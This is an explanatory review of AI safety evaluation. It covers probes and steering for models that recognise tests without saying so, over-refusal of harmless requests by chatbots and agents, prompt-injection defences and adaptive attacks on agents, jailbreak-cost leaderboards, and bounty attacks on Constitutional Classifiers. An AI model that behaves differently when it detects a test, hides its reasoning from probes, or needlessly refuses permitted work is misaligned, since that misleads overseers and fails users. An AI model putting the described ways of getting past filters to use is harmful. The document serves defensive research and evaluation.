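Researchers have started to look at a model's internal activity because its text can't reliably show whether it has recognised a test without saying so, or whether it is lying. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that combines these numbers into a score, which ideally differs between two conditions, such as testing and ordinary use.

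Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs and used the result to score new prompts, half from real conversations and half from a test of honesty. Given a random prompt from each half, the probe at each model's best layer rated the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

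Yet a judge could detect no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test. If the probes measure whether a model recognises a test, counting only stated awareness misses most of that recognition.

The probe scores may measure something other than awareness of being tested. They hardly predicted which responses would voice that awareness, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model and layer. For four of the six models, the strongest correlation was no better than that of a random direction in the activations. Real conversations and honesty tests also differ in subject and style, so a probe might separate them without detecting anything specific to testing. Reporting the best of many layers also makes the separation look somewhat stronger.

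Researchers can test whether a probe's direction influences a model by steering, which means adding that direction to the activations while the model writes. Heidari and colleagues found that steering towards "evaluation" increased voiced awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction affects what models write about being tested. But they did not measure whether the models also behaved more safely, which a developer needs to know to correct a safety score. Strong steering can also damage a model's output. One of their models returned empty responses at some settings, and a careless evaluator could mistake such damage for a change in behaviour.

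*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier work that did measure behaviour. Researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on the kind of data that code handles) to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering the model towards ordinary use made it add type hints less often. Because the researchers had created the habit themselves, they knew what an accurate measurement should find. A habit that arises by accident during months of training may be harder to detect or reverse.

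Outside evaluators usually can't use these methods on commercial models because they have no access to the activations. Developers have access, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against a probe may only make the unwanted reasoning harder to detect. A developer that wants to use a probe to check its safety training therefore has to keep the probe's scores out of that training.

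## What the attack success rate leaves out: harmless requests refused and the attacker's costs

A chatbot that refuses every message has an attack success rate of zero, even with a stronger attack, a larger test or a better judge. Evaluations should therefore also report how much a defence reduces the system's usefulness to ordinary users. In chatbots, the problem is mostly that they refuse harmless requests, while agents more often leave tasks unfinished, for instance when a filter deletes the part of an email that the agent needed.

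### Comparing defences at the same refusal rate

Most filters give each message a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. A developer can get almost any attack success rate by changing the threshold, but lowering it to stop more attacks also blocks more harmless messages.

Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of attacks follow the same curve shifted upwards by $d$. With a threshold of $t$,

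$$\text{over-refusal} = 1-\Phi(t), \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Phi(t-d),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the first curve that lies below $x$. A filter with a larger $d$ is better at telling attacks from harmless messages. Let $d$ be 2.9 for an invented filter A and 3.2 for an invented filter B.

| Thresholds | A: over-refusal | A: attack success | B: over-refusal | B: attack success |
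|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own choice | 10% | 5% | 2% | 13% |
| Both set to refuse 2% | 2% | 20% | 2% | 13% |
| Both set to refuse 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 3% |

At the developers' own thresholds, A's attack success rate is less than half of B's. But when both filters refuse the same share of harmless messages, B has the lower attack success rate at either setting.

A defence with no threshold that an outside tester can adjust, such as safety training, can still be compared with refusing at random. Refusing a random share $r$ of all messages multiplies both the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests answered by $1-r$. A defence that halves both is therefore no better than refusing half of all messages at random.

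How much over-refusal is acceptable depends on how rare and how serious the attacks are. If 100 of a million daily conversations are attacks, cutting the attack success rate from 20% to 10% prevents ten successful attacks a day, while a one-percentage-point rise in over-refusal turns away about 10,000 more harmless requests. That trade-off may be reasonable when the attacks seek help with biological weapons, but hardly when they seek insults.

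### How well tests measure over-refusal

Beyer and colleagues find that few papers on defences report over-refusal together with attack success. Many give scores on tests of general ability instead. Those scores are a poor substitute, because a filter that blocks every question about poisons, even harmless ones, can leave a model's mathematics score unchanged.

The available test sets also have weaknesses. XSTest's 250 harmless requests are clear, but they are few, short and repetitive. If a model refuses 5% of them, the 95% confidence interval extends nearly 3 percentage points either way. According to Beyer and colleagues, larger sets either contain too few difficult examples or include ambiguous requests written by a language model. One such request is for an email resembling a phishing attempt, to teach the user the warning signs. A model that refuses it may be following its developer's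 policy correctly, and counting this as over-refusal penalises the stricter policy.

They recommend extending XSTest or using part of CoCoNot, a newer set with 1,306 requests similar to XSTest's. They had not yet seen anyone use CoCoNot's requests to test a defence. Large sets are more practical here than in tests of attacks, because each harmless request needs only one response and no search for a jailbreak. But a developer also needs a sample of real conversations to measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal, since even a large set of deliberately misleading requests can't show this.

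### What protection costs an agent

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off for ten defences against prompt injection. Using 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases from AgentDojo, they compared AgentDojo's standard static attack with an adaptive one, in which a language model revised the injected text over six rounds. They gave the model only the success rates of earlier versions and did not identify the defence. The table gives the results for eight set-ups with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

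| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter try to remove injected instructions before the agent reads them. The other four restrict what the agent can do. Progent and DRIFT hold it to a plan or policy derived from the user's request, while ROPE and CaMeL check where the values in an action came from. The filters lost much of their apparent protection under adaptive attack, but the restrictions mostly kept theirs. DRIFT's attack success rate more than doubled on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested, but it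 never exceeded 9%.

PIGuard looks perfect in the static test, but the agent completed only 25 of the 57 tasks with it, compared with 38 without. It compares even less well with random refusal on another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where it cut the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 45.6% and the success rate of the stronger of the two attacks from 22.6% to 10.5%. Refusing about half of the tasks at random would have had nearly the same effect on both figures.

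The filters' protection also depended on how specific the user's instructions were. Adaptive attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user told GPT-4o-mini both what action to take and its details. The rate was 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required, though this was based on only 24 cases. A test made up mainly of precise instructions would therefore understate the risk to users who give open-ended ones.

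Ma and colleagues required their adaptive search to produce new text, whereas a real attacker could fall back on the static attack when it works better, so the lower adaptive rates for some defences don't mean that adapting hurts an attacker. Their search was also much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues used to break most of 12 defences, so a more persistent attacker may succeed more often against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE than the low rates suggest. Ma and colleagues give no error bars, and some of them helped to build ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard.

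The measured loss of usefulness varies with the tasks as much as attack success does. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini completed 38 tasks without a defence and 36 with Progent. On AgentDyn, a newer set with more open-ended tasks, the same agent completed 28 of 60 tasks without a defence and four with Progent.

### Whether any success should count as failure

A team can also reject a defence that would have helped. This can happen when the judge misclassifies garbled output from a model defended with circuit breakers as harmful, or when the team sets a standard that no defence can meet. If one success by an attacker with unlimited time and money counts as failure, a defence that takes 1,000 attempts to break gets the same rating as one that takes two.

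There are good reasons for a strict standard. Attackers adapt and share what they find. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to discover and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $10 per person. Discovery also gets cheaper as attack tools improve, so a reassuring estimate can soon be out of date. If a single success could lead to mass casualties, the defender has to worry about the most capable attacker, for whom $10,000 may be a small sum.

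Evaluations should measure the money and effort an attack takes because real attackers face limits. Suppose a company closes an account after five suspicious attempts. If each attempt against one defence has a 10% chance of success, an attacker needs two or three accounts on average. If the chance against another defence is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 200, and opening them takes money and may attract attention. Attackers can break both defences, but the second will stop many more people.

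A company that runs its own model can also repair a weakness after discovering it. If attackers need $T_f$ days on average to find a working jailbreak and the company needs $T_r$ days to notice and block it, the model is exposed for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{T_r}{T_f+T_r}.$$

If repairs take ten days, a model is exposed 10% of the time when its defence takes 90 days to break, and 91% of the time when it takes one day. Nobody can repair the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the strict standard suits such models better. For a hosted model, the attacker's cost is more informative, as long as the estimate covers attacks that other people can reuse.

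### What FAR.AI's prices measure

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026 ranks commercial models by the cost of finding a reusable attack. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if, by their judge's count, it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains. The domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks, and an experienced attacker assembled another 500. The researchers tested each jailbreak on eight requests per domain, then on 24 more if it did well, and used the full set only for those that passed both rounds.

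| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which isn't quite what an attacker would pay for the first one. Some of those jailbreaks are minor variations on each other, and an attacker has to test a candidate many times to be sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues also give an estimate that allows for both. It is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, in the domains where they found any universal jailbreak by random search. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

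For the two unbroken models, the researchers are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak among attacks of this kind, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. After 1,000 random combinations without a success, the true share of universal jailbreaks among such combinations could still be as high as 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 330 on average. This lower bound reflects how much the researchers searched, and is weak evidence of how strong a particular model is. It is also $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search found nothing either.

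The judge's errors may partly explain the empty results in biology, since it missed a third of the real successes in that domain. At that average rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes on the strongest jailbreaks, since hundreds passed in other domains and ten passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, a jailbreak that worked on 80% or 90% of the biology requests could easily have scored below the threshold.

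FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes the results sound more dramatic than the technical report does. It gives $58 as the price of an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain. In the technical report, a jailbreak has to be universal in only one domain, and none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5. The announcement also gives the cost in Grok's cyber domain as $24, where the more careful estimate is $206. Its headline claims a more than hundredfold spread by comparing Grok's simple average with the lower bound for the unbroken models. The gap is still large when the careful estimate is used throughout, at least 70-fold to 140-fold depending on the domain.

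The most important limit is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model under test, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which might cost far less than $14,200 to attack with an adaptive method.

Tests that use a single message can miss differences between models. In *proprietary problems*, by the security vendor Cisco, the attack success rates were 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% for GPT-5.4 when the attacker sent one message. When the attacker could continue over several messages, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Other models in the comparison did better in the longer conversations, so no fixed correction can convert a single-message rate into a multi-message rate.

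The leaderboard's prices also don't reflect how often a model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused every question about chemistry would rank among the safest in that domain.

### A filter that searches for a known secret

Among the defences that have held up under long adaptive attack, one has a record that looks perfect. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, placed three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's hidden instructions. A second model tried to extract them in rounds of ten attacks, revising its approach after each round. Five of the defences, such as warnings in the instructions and a filter on the user's messages, eventually allowed a near-complete leak. An output filter, which blocked any response containing text from the hidden instructions, recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The paper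 gives that total, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks it describes would make 30,000.)

The perfect score comes almost entirely from the test's design, because the filter and the judge checked for nearly the same text. To detect leaks, Deep and colleagues searched each response for the secrets, the chatbot's name and long phrases from the instructions, but the filter had already blocked responses containing such text. Both would have missed an encoded secret. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but still conclude that output filtering was the only defence that held.

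The filter is probably a sensible way to protect a password, which is useful only if the attacker recovers it exactly. It offers no comparable protection against a jailbreak, because instructions for making a poison have no fixed wording to search for. The study didn't measure how often the filter blocked harmless replies, which could happen if the hidden instructions contain ordinary phrases. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

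Placing security rules at both ends of the instructions allowed only trivial leaks in a test of 25 rounds, and a serious leak took 277 rounds. The filter on the user's messages failed after 39 rounds. Both defences count as broken under a strict standard, but the first would score about seven times as high on a measure of the attacker's effort.

That ratio is much less certain than it looks, because each time comes from a single run. If two defences have the same constant chance of failing in each round, one will last at least seven times as long as the other in about a quarter of comparisons. A gap that large is even more likely between the shortest and longest of five runs. Measuring a defence by the time or money needed to break it therefore requires repeating the attack several times from a fresh start.

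### What happened to Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), addresses the harder problem of blocking harmful content that has no fixed wording. The researchers wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples from them, and trained filters for a chatbot's input and output on those examples. They then invited 405 people to attack a protected model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Attackers tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

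In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One submission appeared to succeed, but only because a programming error in the software around the filter let part of a response through after the filter had flagged it. A test of the filter alone would not have found this error.

The paper also reports that the filters raised refusals in real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, but this figure belongs to a different version. The one that people attacked was a prototype that refused far more often. Sharma and colleagues tested the later version automatically, on jailbreaks they had kept out of its training, and it blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without filters. They had good evidence of robustness for one system and of low over-refusal for another.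 (XSTest would have been no help in measuring the second, because 0.38% of 250 requests is about one request.)

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later tests found 13 serious breaches of the earlier design in 695,000 queries. A breach was serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four of the 13 produced such answers to all eight, and the attackers estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours to find. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 result, because the researchers had set the filters to refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, whereas the prototype had been much stricter.

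They compared this design with a new filter that reads each response together with the request. Both had the same refusal rate, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The new filter had two serious breaches in 226,000 queries, less than half the earlier design's rate. The improvement is uncertain because there were so few breaches. If the two designs were equally strong and queries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new filter would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

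A third, cheaper design had five serious breaches in 569,000 queries, and no participant in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the programme later got all eight answers, using automated tools and considerable effort. So an unclaimed bounty is good evidence about the people who tried for it but weaker evidence about other attackers.

The same caution applies to the final design, which nobody fully broke in more than 1,700 hours. If successes arrive at a constant rate, that record is compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 570 hours of similar work. The gain for ordinary users is clearer, since the final design flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 conversations in a million, while the rate Sharma and colleagues had reported amounts to 3,800 in a million. Some of the flagged conversations may have been real attacks, so the share of harmless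 requests refused could be even lower.

Getting past the filters can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. However, Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappeared as models became more capable, so defenders should not count on it.

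Although the earlier designs all failed by the strict standard, breaking them took skilled people tens of hours. That much work would probably stop a casual user, but it would be a minor expense for a well-funded group.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL tries to make an agent's security independent of whether a model recognises an attack. As Ma and colleagues describe it, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Before each action, ordinary code checks where the action's values came from and whether a written policy allows that use. If the policy forbids sending money to an account number that came from an email, rewording the email won't help the attacker.

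The test results fit this reasoning. Across five models, between 0% and 1.8% of attacks succeeded, and adaptive attacks did no better than static ones, apart from a difference of about one case on one model. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the policies and covers only what they control. For example, a rule about payments doesn't stop the agent from repeating a document's false statement in its summary to the user.

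CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, for example, the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 38.6%. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive policies for the new tasks. They cite earlier AgentDyn tests in which it let through no attacks but completed no tasks with any model, the same result as an agent that refuses everything. A company that writes careful policies for a few routine jobs may get much more use out of CaMeL, but it would have to test those jobs to find out how much.

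## Whether faulty evaluation slows progress

A company can find out whether CaMeL suits its routine jobs by trying it on them. Researchers who are deciding what to develop next rely much more on published results. If those results are often wrong, they may spend years on defences that don't work and abandon better ones. Beyer and colleagues conclude that faulty evaluation slows progress, which follows if four claims are true:

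1. Researchers and developers choose defences by their reported results.
2. Those results are often wrong.
3. The errors are large enough to change the choice.
4. Wrong choices take a long time to correct.

Reported results probably guide universities more than companies. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame much of the slow progress on image classifiers on "a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers". Companies also have private test sets, records of real attacks and reports from outside experts. They still publish results from the simpler tests. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on static jailbreaks beside one on longer conversations, but publishing a score doesn't show that the company used it to choose its defences.

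The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), based on tests of more than 30 leading systems, concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company invests in them. Better tests would do little to strengthen safeguards at a company that invests almost nothing in them.

There is plenty of evidence that published results are often wrong. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences and broke most of them. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences from older research on adversarial examples that appeared at leading conferences and later failed, often against standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published. These numbers don't give the share of all defences that fail, because critics tend to pick defences that are prominent or look suspicious.

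### When an error changes the choice

Suppose a team has 20 candidate defences. Attacks succeed 30% of the time against 19 of them and 20% of the time against the other. The team tests each candidate on a separate set of 50 requests and keeps the one with the lowest measured attack success rate.

Any particular ordinary candidate has only about a 12% chance of beating the best one. But there are 19 of them, and the luckiest will have a measured rate of about 18% on average, which is lower than the best candidate's true rate. With the normal approximation, the probability that the team picks the best candidate is

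$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\,\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.10-\sigma_1 z}{\sigma_0}\right)\right]^{19} dz \approx 0.39.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the area under it that lies to the left of $x$. The standard errors are $\sigma_1 = 0.057$ for the best candidate and $\sigma_0 = 0.065$ for each of the others, and $z$ is the number of standard errors by which the best candidate's measured rate exceeds its true rate. The nineteenth power is the probability that all the others do worse.

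Picking at random would succeed 5% of the time, so even this small test helps a lot. Yet the average true rate of the chosen defence is 26%, and the team gets only 39% of the available improvement. If a field made many such choices in sequence, and each mistake wasted one round, it would need about 2.6 times as many rounds as it would with perfect tests.

With 500 requests per candidate, the team picks the best one 99.8% of the time. It can get much of this benefit by retesting only the five leading candidates on 500 new requests each, which brings the total for both rounds to 3,500 requests instead of 10,000. The best candidate reaches that shortlist about 82% of the time, and the team then nearly always picks it.

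A judge that makes more mistakes on one defence than on the others causes a different problem. If it marks about 19% of the best candidate's harmless responses as harmful, and makes no other mistakes, it adds 15 percentage points to that candidate's rate. The table gives the chance that the team still picks the best candidate.

| Points that the judge adds to the best candidate | 50 requests each | 500 requests each |
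|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 16% | 71% |
| 15 | 1% | about 0.01% |

The best candidate's true advantage is 10 points. With an error of 5 points, it still has the lowest expected rate, so a larger test makes choosing it more likely. With an error of 15 points, another candidate has the lowest expected rate, so a larger test makes the wrong choice almost certain.

Errors of this size are plausible, since two popular judges disagreed by up to 24 points on some models. But the example is an unlucky case, because the whole error falls on the one good candidate. If the judge added 15 points to all 20 candidates, the ranking would stay the same. More typically, the judge is somewhat too strict or too lenient on each candidate, by different amounts. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the team picks the best candidate only about 56% of the time, even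 with unlimited requests.

This assumes that a better candidate exists. If all 20 had a true rate of 30%, perfect tests would prevent false hope but would not give the team a better defence.

### How quickly researchers correct mistakes

Schwinn and colleagues predicted in February 2025 that outsiders would expose fewer faulty defences for language models than they had for image classifiers. Language models cost more to run and automatic attacks on them are less efficient, which would leave many researchers without the resources or the incentive to retest other people's work.

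The prediction now looks too pessimistic for well-known defences. Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR in the year it appeared, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences in a single study in 2025, and Rosati and colleagues challenged *Deep Ignorance* the year after its publication. The prediction may still be right about the many little-known defences. It is probably also right about good defences that lost an unfair comparison, because researchers get more attention for breaking a well-known defence than for showing that an overlooked one works.

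Commercial systems are harder to recheck because they keep changing. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update models without announcing it, so a researcher who gets a different result may have tested a different system. Schwinn and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Zou and colleagues found that attacks developed on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some companies soon updated their models to resist those attacks, but outsiders still can't tell whether the models became more robust or the companies only blocked the published attacks.

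Special access doesn't always solve this. According to The Decoder, the UK institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify the final version.

Faulty evaluation can also slow research even when nobody chooses the wrong defence, because teams have to rerun earlier defences in their own set-up before they can compare them fairly. This is perhaps the safest part of Beyer and colleagues' argument, because it doesn't depend on how often published rankings are wrong. However, they don't estimate how much time the field loses.

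### Careless tests and badly defined problems

The most pessimistic published claims concern the field's progress as well as its tests. Schwinn and colleagues warn that the field risks "treading water". Rando and colleagues, in their 2026 conference paper, warn that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". Their title, which says that the field "is not making any progress", overstates their argument. They accept that models may be getting safer on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

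Both papers criticise careless tests and badly defined problems. A test is careless if the team could have done better with the knowledge it had, for instance by using a stronger attack or reading some of the responses. A problem is badly defined if even a conscientious team can't say what would count as success. There is no formal definition of a harmful response, so testing with more requests won't settle whether a half-correct answer about a poison is a failure. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may type.

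Researchers studying image classifiers agreed on clear limits for attacks. For example, an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Real attackers face no such limit, but a classifier that could be fooled within it was certainly not robust, and using the same limit let researchers compare results.

Research on image models makes it hard to blame vague definitions for all of the slow progress. The problem there was clearly defined, yet many researchers still tested their defences badly. According to Rando and colleagues, it remains largely unsolved after a decade, despite detailed guidelines and much stronger attacks. Some of the slow progress must therefore come from the difficulty of the problem. Better evaluation can show how hard the problem is, but it can't make it easier.

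Researchers also lose a useful check for careless tests when they move from images to language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always win, since they can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If a defence appeared to survive such an attacker, the test had to be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't work for language models, because automatic attacks on them often fail even without restrictions.

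One proposal is to build test models with a known weakness. A developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Because that input certainly exists, an attack that fails to obtain the key has missed it, so researchers can measure how good the attack is. They also need no judge, because a program can search the response for the key.

They also propose reporting each kind of harm separately. For instance, some test sets count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A single overall score mixes such design decisions with real weaknesses.

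Narrow tests can also mislead, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge. Some image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes failed when the colours or the weather in the picture changed. People found simple rewordings that defeated most leading language models and that automatic attacks had missed. A test in which a model must keep a key secret also leaves out the filters and account monitoring of a real service. Such a test is probably best used to identify strong attacks, which researchers can then run on realistic systems.

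Rando and colleagues would still allow research on vague problems where the danger is clear and immediate. They ask each paper to state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it by the right standard.

### Why other fields advanced with flawed measures

Beyer and colleagues list several objections to their own argument. Researchers have criticised the usual measures of image generation as biased and inconsistent with human judgement, yet image generators improved very quickly. Salaudeen and Hardt found in 2024 that improvements in model design on one dataset often carry over to other datasets. A large enough improvement also shows up even in a noisy test.

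These examples show that progress is possible with flawed measures, but image generation might have advanced faster with better ones.

Anybody could also look at the pictures from an image generator, so users would soon have noticed if a measure had favoured ugly ones. Research on defences lacks this safeguard, because ordinary conversations don't show whether a chatbot would resist a skilled attacker. The failures stay hidden until somebody finds an attack, and a criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

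The finding by Salaudeen and Hardt concerns changes in data that nobody designed to defeat a particular model. If new photographs are harder than the old ones, they are likely to be harder for most models. An attacker, by contrast, looks for the change that does the most damage to the particular defence in use. Some rankings survive such attacks, as PIGuard's lead did in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, but others change. The reply is therefore stronger for claims that a filter will also stop other familiar jailbreaks than for claims that it will stop new ones.

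The point about large effects is correct for noise and partly correct for bias. If the test is large enough, a team can still pick a very good defence despite a badly biased judge. Suppose the best of the 20 candidates had a true rate of 5% instead of 20%, and the judge again added 15 points. Its expected measured rate would be 20%, so the team would pick it 39% of the time with 50 requests and 99.8% of the time with 500, the same as in the first version of the example, which had no judge error.

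But a defence's measured effect can be much larger than its real effect. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done very well against older attacks.

The comparison with image classifiers may also be too gloomy. Schwinn and colleagues note that text gives defenders an opportunity that images did not, since a chatbot's filter can examine the meaning of both the request and the response. An image classifier outputs only a label, which contains nothing to inspect, and attempts to detect altered images mostly failed. Constitutional Classifiers took skilled attackers many hours to defeat, which fits this explanation.

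### Evidence that safeguards have improved

Faulty evaluation has not stopped progress altogether, as some new models are harder to break than old ones. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

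This is better evidence than a static test because the attackers could adapt and eventually succeeded. But it consists of only two measurements. Even if both systems were equally strong and attackers found jailbreaks at a constant average rate, one search would take at least 42 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. The institute also presumably didn't pick the pair at random.

The first attack was also quick because the experts used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new method. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore be due to a company blocking known attacks. Blocking them protects people from attackers who can only copy existing methods, but it may do less to deter an expert.

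The institute doesn't name the two systems, so readers can't tell whether the same company made both. Companies differ a great deal at any one time. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* about 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and about five hours for another's. Timm and colleagues likewise found a wide spread in the cost of breaking different companies' models in July 2026. If the 10-minute system came from a company with weak safeguards and the seven-hour system from one with strong safeguards, some of the apparent change over time would be a difference between companies.

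Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that attackers improve too. Experts who have spent two years building tools should break a given model faster than before, so the measured increase in attack time may understate how much stronger the defence became. For the model's users, however, the relevant attackers are those with today's tools.

The improvement is also narrow. Breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute saw much less progress on open-weight models. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

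In more recent results, models still differ widely in how easily attackers can break them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a public competition in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break more than 20 models. Overall, 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Even at 0.3%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 230 messages if every message were an independent attempt.

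Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark questions private, which reduces the risk that developers train on them. On its tests of biological misuse, a single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon, two models from the same week in November. These are current success rates, so they don't show whether models have improved over time.

Some companies seem to have made real progress on some dangers, which counts against the claim that the field is making none. It counts less against the claim that faulty evaluation slows progress, because the largest measured gains came in biology, where expert attackers repeatedly searched for weaknesses and reported them to the companies. Davies says that the institute worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers and with OpenAI on GPT-5, and helped to fix the weaknesses it found. Good tests may therefore have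 sped up the work. But the same companies also spent more on defences against biological misuse, and nobody has separated the effect of the testing from that of the spending.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can rise over several generations of models without any advance in safety research. In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on many safety benchmarks with a measure of their general ability, and found that many of the scores rose with general ability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as progress in safety. A team may be wasting its effort if it works to improve a score that would have risen anyway as models became more capable.

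The problem seems smaller for resistance to jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute used attacks from a public competition to compare models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies describes a slight positive trend, far too weak to explain a 40-fold change in attack time.

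Noise in the two measures would make the relationship look weaker than it is. If 70% of the variation in each measure were real and the rest random error, the corrected R² would be

$$\frac{0.097}{0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.20,$$

which is still low. GPQA is also only one measure of ability, so the result doesn't rule out a closer link with some other skill.

Greater ability can even lower a model's safety score. A more capable model that gives in to an attack writes a more useful answer, which counts as a worse failure on StrongREJECT's scale. A weak model may look safe because it misunderstands a disguised request, as Ministral-8B often did.

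Safetywashing matters most when a company compares its new model with its previous one. A team that tests two filters on the same model holds general ability almost constant, so safetywashing should seldom lead it to choose the wrong filter.

### Who has a reason to run better tests

Weak tests persist even though most of the remedies in earlier sections are well known, partly because the person best placed to run a strong attack on a defence is often its inventor, who has something to lose if the attack succeeds. A paper that reports a 2% attack success rate is more attractive than one that reports 2% against old attacks and 70% against a new one.

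Peer review should correct for this, but the 50 or more broken defences that Schwinn and colleagues count had all passed it. Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that ignore good practice, and conferences to write mandatory guidelines for each subfield. Two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, have begun to include reproducibility guidelines. But general rules are easy to dismiss if they require something unrealistic, such as a full-size test of an attack that needs hundreds of thousands of model runs per request.

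Shared software would make good tests easier to run, and several research groups have built some. Many researchers still write their own because, as Beyer and colleagues explain from experience, the shared packages can be inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn. Maintaining a package also takes years of work for which universities give little credit. Researchers have less reason to adopt a package that may stop working before their next paper.

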